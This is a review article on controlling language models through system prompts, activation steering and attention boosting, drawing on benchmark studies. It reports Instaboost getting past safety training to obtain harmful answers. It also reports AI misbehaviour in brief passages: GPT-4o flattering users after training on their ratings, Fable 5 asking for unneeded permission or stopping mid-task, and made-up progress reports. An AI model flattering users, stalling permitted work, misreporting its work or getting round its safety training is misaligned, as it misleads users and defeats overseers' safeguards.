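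A loss of this size is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 programming tasks. That figure has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.5. A true fall of 3 points would often be indistinguishable from noise. Developers therefore need many tasks, or repeated runs of the same ones, to detect a side effect that thousands of users may notice.

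The length limits do not explain all the complaints, because many came earlier. Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on March 4, a change it reversed on April 7. On March 26, it had also introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier thinking in some sessions, which it fixed on April 10. The three problems affected different users at different times, which made the overall decline look vague and hard to trace. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines.

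### Prompts as temporary repairs

Companies also use prompts to suppress behaviour that a model has learned in training. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

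Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the system prompt from before and after the change. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone with one to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the instruction to match the user's vibe was not the cause, although it had seemed an obvious one and an OpenAI employee had said that the original system message had unintended effects. Other observers reported that the instruction had been in the prompt for much longer.

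OpenAI later pointed to training as a cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases.

The patch showed how quickly a company can use a prompt to change a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is less clear how well the patch worked. OpenAI says it meant the new prompt to reduce much of the harm, but it gives no measurements, and it began restoring the old model the next day. The rollback suggests that OpenAI did not consider the prompt a sufficient fix. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes plans to change both the system prompts and the training.

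Better testing might have caught the problem before release. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the favourable results. The users' approval was weak evidence, because users may well reward flattery.

xAI used a similar stopgap in July 2025, when users noticed that its new model, Grok 4, often consulted Musk's opinions on controversial subjects. The company added a line telling the model not to base its views on its developers' public statements. The prompt itself noted that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works", as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports.

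In 2026, OpenAI had to discourage its models from mentioning goblins. ChatGPT had offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, and a reward used in training favoured words for creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company retired the personality in March, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the habit became part of its ordinary behaviour. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

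OpenAI addressed the problem in its coding tool, Codex, by instructing it not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction leaves the learned tendency to mention these creatures in place, and OpenAI published a command for Codex users who prefer to keep the goblin references.

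## Prompts compared with changes to internal activations

A developer can ask for text that is "slightly" or "much" more formal, but can't set the strength of a prompt to a number. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations, and the developer can set the strength of that vector to a number. Researchers have tested this method on open-weight models because it needs access to those activations.

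### How activation steering works

The activations at each layer are a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long. Activation steering assumes that a trait such as honesty corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving the activations in that direction strengthens the trait. The simplest way to find the direction is called difference-in-means:

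1. Researchers collect texts that show the trait and texts that show its opposite. For honesty, the question "Is the sky often blue?" might appear once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. The model reads all the texts, and the software records the activations at a chosen layer.
3. The software averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other: v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)
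4. While the model responds to new prompts, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at that layer: h′ = h + αv

Suppose a model had two activations per token instead of thousands. If they average (3, 1) on text with a trait and (1, 2) on text without it, the steering vector is the difference, (2, −1). Adding this vector at a strength α of 0.5 changes activations of (4, 4) to (5, 3.5). A strength of −0.5 changes them to (3, 4.5), which should weaken the trait. A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

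### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this kind of steering with prompting on lists of 500 concepts, using the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The model had to answer an ordinary request while working in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for relevance to the request (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

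score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

A fluent, relevant response that only partly includes the concept scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½), or 1.5. A zero on any measure makes the overall score zero, so a vector scores zero if it makes the model write about the bridge and ignore the request. For each vector, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the test requests and used the best one on the other half.

Prompting averaged 0.894, difference-in-means 0.239, and the best activation method, ReFT-r1, 0.543. ReFT-r1 learns its vector by training on examples that contain the concept. The gap between prompting and ReFT-r1 was wider on the larger model. Prompting averaged 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Responses became steadily less relevant as the strength of a vector increased.

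Another model wrote a prompt for each concept, and these prompts were more elaborate than a bare request. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports an average length of 93 tokens in a replication. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add that the comparison can seem unfair because companies train these models to follow prompts. That objection matters to someone studying how networks represent concepts, but it matters less to a developer choosing a method for models trained this way.

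### Replies and later methods

Some replies concern sparse autoencoders, which scored only 0.165. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each with a direction that can serve as a steering vector. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that most features either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, but not both. Choosing features that affect the output nearly tripled the scores. Jørgensen and Hansen used tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to choose and label features. Their best results came close to those of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, but they describe these results as "still not fully competitive with prompting".

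Other researchers improved the steering vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and narrowed the gap between steering vectors and prompting. HyperSteer trains a second network to turn a written instruction into a change in activations.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went further by imitating prompts. They ran the same response through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt had changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary vector pushes every token equally. Their method therefore learns a direction together with a small function that sets the strength for each token:

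h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v

Here λ(h) depends on the token's activations, and α still sets the overall strength. The version that changes every layer scored higher on AxBench than the prompts did. The table compares scores for layer 20, except for this version.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Sparse autoencoder, original test | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
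| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The lead is only 4% on the 9-billion-parameter model. It is 19% on the smaller model, but the responses there were noticeably less relevant to the request. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found a similar trade-off among activation methods on AxBench. The methods with the strongest effects lost the most when it counted only concepts that met a demanding standard of fluency and relevance.

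Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models towards being evil, flattering or prone to making things up. When matched with prompting for coherence, their method scored higher than prompting by about one point out of 100 on two Llama models and by 12 points on Qwen2.5 7B. The method still needs steering prompts to imitate and must be trained for each new trait, much as older methods that changed word probabilities needed a classifier for each attribute.

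### Broad goals and exact wording

Much of the disagreement between studies may come from differences in how specific their goals are. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same goals at three levels of detail. For example, a model might have to express autonomy, express it by describing self-directed choices, or use the word "self-authored". The table gives Gemma 2 9B's personality scores, which combine concept, relevance and fluency as AxBench does, but run from 0 to 4.

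| Method | General trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

The vectors did about as well as the prompt or slightly better, except when the goal was a particular word. A prompt can quote the word, but a vector averaged over many texts captures their general character and may lose a detail like that. Xu and colleagues think this helps explain why prompting did so well on AxBench, which includes many narrow concepts.

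The same weakness appeared when Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting instructions from IFEval on four small models. Prompts achieved 62% to 86% compliance, while the single-layer version of their method achieved 55% to 66%. Five of the 12 types of instruction include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for the whole type can't specify. Combining the prompt and the vector raised compliance to between 83% and 93%, although coherence fell by up to six points out of 100.

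### Control and quality in summaries

Braun and colleagues also found that adding a vector to a prompt helped steer summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They made difference-in-means vectors from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and tested 13 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. On Llama 3.2 1B, a prompt asking for an optimistic summary raised the average sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27. A vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2.

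This extra control reduced the quality of the summaries at steering strengths above 2, whereas prompts had a negligible effect on quality. The models first invented facts that suited the requested sentiment, then repeated words associated with it. Steering for readability led to fewer invented facts, probably because readability concerns style more than content.

With Gemma 3 12B, a prompt combined with a vector at strength 0.5 shifted sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction. The vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. The combination gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths.

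Braun and colleagues conclude that prompting gives weaker control than changing internal activations, but their detailed results support this mainly for small models. On larger models, the two methods were about equally strong because prompting improved more with size.

### The same text as a prompt and as a vector

Prompts and vectors usually come from different texts, which makes their strengths hard to compare. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) used the same texts for both, in four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One text told the model to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible, and the other called for extreme caution. The researchers put each text in the system prompt, then separately made a vector from the difference between the activations the two texts produced.

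Two gambling games measured the models' behaviour. In one, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, and each card could add points or bring a large loss. The models also answered questionnaires about personality and willingness to take risks. A dose of 1 moved the activations at each steered layer along the vector by one standard deviation of their usual variation in that direction.

At that dose, the prompt had a median of 11 times the vector's effect. The researchers measured effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a risky answer and that of a cautious one. If a prompt raised the probability of a risky answer from 50% to 75%, a vector with an eleventh of the effect would raise it to 52.5%.

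Higher doses narrowed the gap for some texts but not others. The table shows the vector's effect as a multiple of the prompt's for the texts written for the card game and for one text that mentions no game.

| Text | Measure | Dose 1 | Dose 4 | Dose 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to take risks | Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.92 | 1.64 |
| Command to take risks | Questionnaires | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Stated intention to seek gains | Behaviour | 0.28 | 1.32 | 3.32 |
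| Stated intention to seek gains | Questionnaires | 0.81 | 3.40 | 5.94 |
| Description of a thrill-seeker | Behaviour | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Description of a thrill-seeker | Questionnaires | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

A developer can set a vector's dose exactly but can't predict from the dose how much behaviour will change. At a dose of 8, one vector had more than three times its corresponding prompt's effect on behaviour, and another had less than a tenth of its prompt's effect. The dose has to be tuned separately for each text and each behaviour.

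In four of the 28 combinations of model and text, all on Qwen2.5 7B, the vector moved behaviour in the wrong direction overall, whereas none of the prompts did.

With either method, describing a personality changed the questionnaire answers much more than the gambling. About half of the total effect of prompts that gave instructions about the game was on behaviour, compared with 15% for prompts that described a person. A developer who wants cautious decisions should therefore give instructions about the decisions, since telling a model that it is a cautious person may mainly change how it describes itself.

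### When a vector pushes the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested difference-in-means vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and attitudes. On about a third of the questions, the vector made the desired answer less likely relative to the other one, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Many of these shifts may have been too small to change the answer. The study did not test how often prompts shift answers the wrong way on the same questions.

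Steering worked best when the differences within the contrasting pairs of texts pointed in similar directions. For example, differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1) average (2, 0), which is close to both. Differences of (2, 1) and (−2, 1) average (0, 1), because the larger parts cancel out, and the resulting vector describes neither pair well. Developers can check how similar the directions are before they use a vector. The researchers tried seven kinds of prompts for building the vectors, and none was clearly better. A longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours.

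Results can also differ between models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The original studies had tested only a few models.

### Boosting attention to the instruction

Instaboost, a method from Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, keeps the written instruction and changes how much influence it has inside the network. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Instaboost multiplies the weights of the instruction's tokens by a number M, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. If the instruction originally had a share a of the attention, its new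 share is

Ma / (Ma + 1 − a)

An instruction that had 10% of the attention gets 36% when M is 5 and 69% when M is 20. The developer can set the strength numerically, as with a vector, but doesn't have to collect contrasting texts.

The researchers tested Instaboost on Llama 3 8B, choosing M for each task and rejecting values that made the text too incoherent. On tasks where prompts worked better than vectors, such as expressing anger, Instaboost succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 90% for the prompt alone and 40% for the best vector method. The gain was much larger on requests for harmful content, which the model had been trained to refuse. A prompt telling it to comply almost never worked, but Instaboost obtained harmful answers to 89% of requests in one test set and 67% in another, more than the vectors did. Anyone running an open-weight model could use Instaboost to get around safety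 training. Vectors did better than Instaboost only at making the model express joy.

Boosting attention might also help when an instruction is a small part of a long conversation, but these tests used short inputs.

### Which method does better

Prompts are better for exact wording, for instructions with specific details, and for preserving text quality. They also need no training data or access to the model's activations. Vectors can give stronger control over broad qualities such as sentiment, especially in small models, and the best recent ones slightly outperform prompts on AxBench. Models often follow instructions more reliably with a prompt and a moderate vector together than with either alone, but their output is somewhat less coherent.

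Vectors may also be harder for users to override. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports that RePS continued to suppress unwanted concepts under attacks that defeated instructions in the prompt. A user can write text that contradicts a system prompt, but can't remove a vector that the developer's software adds at every step.

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Prompting worked better on larger models, both on AxBench and in the summaries, so the advantages of vectors may be smaller on the leading commercial models. Only the companies that run those models can test this directly.

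## System prompts in long conversations and under conflicting instructions

Most of the experiments so far used one request and one response, but developers expect a system prompt to still apply after dozens of messages, including some from users who ask for something different.

### Instruction drift

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured instruction drift by having two copies of the same model talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt. For example, one was told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. To test the French-speaking copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the other copy's latest message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. Language-detection software then estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The test questions never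 became part of the conversation, so they could not remind the model of its instructions.

The researchers wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds, covering language, character, answer format, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. They then had two copies of a model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B Chat followed its system prompt less and less as the rounds went on, with a significant decline within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Llama also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, although it had seen only that copy's messages. Imitation does not fully explain the drift, because Llama still drifted when the other copy had no system prompt.

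Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the system prompt was declining. They measured the share of attention that one head in the smaller Llama 2 7B gave to the system prompt. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all the text, the share would have fallen with every new token, whoever wrote it.

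This shows only that attention and obedience declined together. To test the link, the researchers increased the attention directly, as Instaboost does, but with a different formula. If the system prompt has a share π of the attention, their method changes it to

π′ = πᵏ

where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model followed its system prompt better, but scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages had a similar cost. It worked better than the attention method in later rounds and worse in early ones, and it used up space in the input. Both models date from 2023, so the speed at which they drifted says little about current ones.

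### Answering only in French

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt's effect on hidden states fades in small open-weight models. Xiang placed two different prompts before the same text and compared the resulting hidden states. In most layers of the trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7. At ten times the distance from the prompt, the difference is therefore about 20% to 28% as large.

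Xiang then tried to keep an instruction strong by giving it more attention as the text grew. Like Instaboost, the method multiplies the attention weights of the prompt's tokens. The multiplier is

(n/P)ˢ

where n is the number of tokens so far, P is the length of the prompt and s sets the strength. For a 30-token prompt after 3,000 tokens, a strength of 0.5 multiplies the weights by 10.

Two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models received a system prompt with the instruction to answer only in French. In single replies of 2,048 tokens, the 0.5-billion-parameter model stayed entirely in French 31% of the time without a boost and 94% of the time with a boost of strength 0.5. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 84% to 94–100%, depending on the boost.

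The gain was smaller in conversations. Xiang ran 32 eight-turn conversations with the larger model, in which the user wrote in English and kept asking for the next chapter of a story. Without a boost, the French share fell from 90% in the first turn to between 81% and 87% in later ones, and 25 conversations stayed in French throughout. Boost strengths of 0.1 and 0.25 raised this to 27 and 29 conversations. The best result is only four conversations above the baseline, which could be chance. A constant boost of the same average size did about as well, with 27 and 28 conversations, so the extra attention probably matters more than adjusting it to the length of the text.

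Boosting attention also made the model write about its instruction more often. In the single replies, the share of the larger model's outputs that included text about the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this text was filler after the story had ended, because Xiang forced the model to write to a fixed length. In the conversations, the extra text about the instruction came mostly in the first reply, and replies were about 10% shorter.

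An instruction to reply in French may be unusually easy for a model to keep following, because each French reply becomes part of the text that the model continues and makes the next reply more likely to be French. An instruction that has not yet applied, such as how to handle a refund, has no earlier replies to reinforce it.

### Requests spread over several messages

Users often reveal what they want gradually. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects models by splitting complete requests into pieces. One request asked how long Jay would need to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight. The user then added details about his sister, his speed, the target of 60 and the melting, at most one per turn.

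A model that has been given every detail except the melting will probably answer three hours. Melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. To get this right, the model has to change its earlier answer when the last detail arrives.

The researchers took 600 requests from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, and split them into pieces. They tested 15 models, with GPT-4o mini simulating the user, and ran each request ten times in each format. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the request arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on maths problems. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the others.

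Putting all the pieces into one message as a list preserved 95% of the original performance, so the splitting lost little information. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks, including scores for two methods that tried to improve performance by repeating what the user had said.

| How the user gave the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
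| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, with all of them repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| In pieces, with earlier ones repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Even a full reminder at the end recovered only about half the loss. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one with all the requirements in the first message.

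Laban and Hayashi divided the loss into lower ability and greater unreliability. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of a model's scores on the same request, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. For example, if those percentiles fall from 90 and 70 to 85 and 35, ability drops from 90 to 85, while unreliability rises from 20 to 50. They found that, on average, ability fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

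Four of the six tasks were scored only as right or wrong. On these tasks, if a model's success rate on a request falls from 95% to 60%, its 90th percentile score is still a success, but its 10th percentile score changes from a success to a failure. The small fall in ability therefore means that the models could still solve most of the same problems some of the time, which is of little benefit to a user who has only one conversation.

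Lowering the temperature did not eliminate unreliability when requests arrived in pieces. A temperature of 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points with complete requests, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 with requests in pieces, where GPT-4o mini's did not improve. A small difference in an early reply changes what the user says next and what the model builds on later.

The researchers found that models often attempted a full answer too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own mistakes. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the root cause is a failure to understand what the user intends, not a lack of ability. The two accounts are largely compatible, since a model that recognized an incomplete request could ask a question or wait. The simulated user may have made the task harder than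 usual by giving so little information at a time, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable even when the request was split into only two pieces.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) found a similar loss on four tasks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed only about 60% as well as they did when all the pieces came in one message. In the same paper, training models with rewards for correct answers and for abstaining improved results on every task. *Found in Conversation* (2026) and *MAIGO* (2026) use the same comparison to evaluate training methods in which a model learns from its own output. The figures for leading models still come from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may lose less.

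### Long tasks in 2026

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says the model has "strong instruction retention across long, complex tasks", including runs that last several days, but gives no measurements. The claim also concerns a different situation from the snowball problem. An agent on a long run often has to keep to a goal that was well specified from the start, whereas Laban and Hayashi's models had to revise their answers as requirements arrived. A model could be good at one and poor at the other.

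Fable 5 retains instructions well, but Anthropic reports occasional lapses deep into long sessions. The model may announce its next step and then stop without taking it, ask for permission it does not need, or suggest starting a new session. For agents that work without supervision, Anthropic recommends reminding the model that the user is not watching and that it should finish the work before ending its turn. Anthropic also recommends telling the model to check each progress report against its tool results, which almost eliminated made-up reports in Anthropic's tests.

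OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, which covers their behaviour in general and sets out whose instructions they should follow when instructions conflict.

### The intended order of authority

When a developer's instructions conflict with a user's, OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec says that "the developer message should take precedence" (quoted in Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Control Illusion*). For example, a system prompt that asks for English would outrank a user's request for French. The company's own limits rank above both the developer and the user, and text that the model reads while working, such as a web page or tool output, ranks below both. Such text may contain useful information, but it has no authority to instruct the model.

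The order reflects responsibility. The developer built the product and may restrict it for legal or practical reasons that the user can't see. The user decides the task, so a document the user wants summarized should not be able to change it.

Researchers teach models to follow this order by training them on conversations with conflicting instructions. For example, if the system prompt requires English and the user asks for French, a program can check the language of the response and reward the model for English during reinforcement learning. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) lists several such methods, along with others that change the network. One adds a learned signal to every token to mark whether it came from the system prompt, the user or outside data. Another retrains only the attention heads that are most sensitive to conflicts.

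### Control Illusion

Geng and colleagues tested the order with six kinds of simple conflict: English or French, capitals or lower case, long or short answers, many or few sentences, including or avoiding certain keywords, and using a word often or rarely. They combined these with 100 ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. For each combination, they put one instruction in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, then swapped them, which gave 1,200 prompts.

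The table shows how often the models followed the system prompt's instruction. The first column gives the rate for the same instructions without a conflict, for comparison. In the last column, the system prompt also included "You must always follow this constraint".

| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
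| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

Across these and other versions of the prompts, the averages ranged from 9.6% for Qwen to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. A model that ignored the order of authority and always wrote in English would still obey the system prompt in half of the language conflicts, because the system prompt required English in half of them. Scores near 10% are worse than that, and mean that the model usually followed the user or neither instruction.

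All six models also had biases of their own, favouring lower case over capitals and more than ten sentences over fewer than five. They rarely pointed out the conflict. Qwen did so in 0.1% of responses, GPT-4o in 12% and Llama 3.1 70B in 20.3%. When GPT-4o did point out the conflict, it followed the user's instruction less than 1% of the time. OpenAI had trained its models on the order of authority, which probably explains why they did better than the rest.

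### Newer tests

The system prompt differs from the user's message in both authority and position, since it comes first. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these effects in 14 open-weight models. AI agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions, and the researchers reviewed the scenarios. A program scored almost 1.9 million replies. In a typical scenario, the developer's policy specifies field names like "userName", but the user asks for "user-name". The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the instructions.

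When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. If a developer accidentally writes contradictory instructions in one system prompt, the model will therefore probably follow the earlier one, but a later message may well override both.

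When a user, tool or saved note contradicted an instruction the developer had given at the start of the conversation, all the Qwen models followed the developer less than half the time. Qwen3 14B did so in 6% of these conflicts with thinking turned off and 17% with it on. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which the company trained to put developers above users, usually followed the developer. So this training can work, but an open-weight model may not have had enough of it.

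Putting an instruction in the system message sometimes made models less likely to follow it. In scenarios about choosing a tool or a place to write a file, every model followed the developer's policy less often, by 6 to 49 percentage points, when it was in the system message than when the same text came first in a user message labelled as the policy. By the researchers' count of typical phrases, no model mentioned the conflict or hedged about it in more than 3% of replies.

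*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also found that, of the eight models it tested, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some were unaffected by where an instruction appeared. Google's larger Gemma 4 models favoured the system prompt more strongly than the smaller ones. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, and its internal activations showed which side it would follow. Shifting those activations raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four conflicts.

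Leading models do much better in *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026). The benchmark's system prompts set rules, such as avoiding a word, staying on permitted topics or reporting every detail of a record, and the user then asked for something that broke the rule. Over 499 such conflicts, 32 model configurations kept to the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so 98.3% of the time. Compliance varied widely between rules. Models kept to limits on topic and opinion 94% of the time, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53% of the time.

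The rise from *Control Illusion* is too large to be due to better models alone. Many of the newer test's rules are prohibitions, which a model can satisfy by refusing, whereas *Control Illusion* required a full response in a specified form. A language model also judges some of the responses in the newer test. But GPT-5.4's score of 98.3% is close to the maximum, so it clearly can put a developer's rule above a user's request.

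McCauley and colleagues also varied how firmly the system prompt stated the rule. A second, firmer version added an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. A third also specified the exact refusal.

| Model | Plain rule | Firmer rule | Firmer rule and set refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
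| Qwen3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of 32 configurations | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

The firmer wording removed about two thirds of the failures. To pass in the last column, a response also had to give the prescribed refusal, and two instructions were again harder to satisfy than one. The drop there therefore does not mean that models broke the original rule more often.

Earlier attempts to fix conflicts by prompting were less successful. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports that on IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, telling models the general order of authority helped little. The firmer rules in *IH-Benchmark* each applied to a particular requirement. The models tested there were also newer, so the wording may not explain all of the difference.

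### Defaults and rules

A model is sometimes right to yield to the user, though these tests count it as a failure. One developer may write "Answer in English" as a default that users can change, because most customers speak English. If a customer asks for French, that developer would probably want the model to oblige. Another developer may write the same sentence as a rule, because the staff who have to review every reply can read only English.

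Some of the system prompts in *Control Illusion* are ambiguous in this way. "Your response should contain at least 10 sentences" does not specify what the model should do if the user wants fewer than five, and many developers would want the user to get the shorter answer. The version with emphasis removes much of the ambiguity and raised GPT-4o's score from 47% to 64%, so some of the apparent disobedience may have been a reasonable reading of the prompt. Ambiguity is less likely to explain the remaining 36%.

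A fair test has to make clear which kind of instruction the developer means. Test designers can do this by pairing the same user request with different system prompts.

| System prompt | Correct reply when the user asks for French |
|---|---|
| "Answer in English unless the user asks for another language." | French |
| "Answer only in English, even if the user asks for another language, because our staff must be able to review every reply." | English |
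| "Answer in English." | Unclear, so the test should not score it |

A model that always gives users what they ask for passes only the first case, and a model that always answers in English passes only the second. A test with only the second case would give the English-only model a perfect score, even though it would frustrate users of the first product. The test also needs conversations in which the user does not ask for French, to check that the model answers in English when no instructions conflict.

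The reason in the second prompt may also help. Anthropic says that Fable 5 tends to perform better when the prompt explains the intent behind a request. The reason also covers cases the prompt does not mention, such as a user who wants only the greeting in French.

To separate drift from conflict, a developer can make the same request for French in the second turn and again in the fortieth. If the model follows the English-only rule the first time but breaks it the second, the rule has weakened as the conversation has grown longer. If English is only the default, the prompt should also specify whether a user's choice of another language applies to one reply or to the rest of the conversation. Otherwise, a return to English after one reply in French could be drift, obedience or a mistake.

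## Old prompts on new model versions

Even a prompt that keeps working over long conversations has been tested on only one version of a model. Companies often replace their models, and the same prompt can have a different effect on the next version.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

OpenAI updated GPT-4 between March and June 2023 and kept both versions available to developers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested both versions on the same prompts, at a temperature of 0.1 to limit random variation.

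| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Yes-or-no answers in exactly the requested form | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Programs that passed their tests as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% |
| Questions answered through a Wikipedia search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

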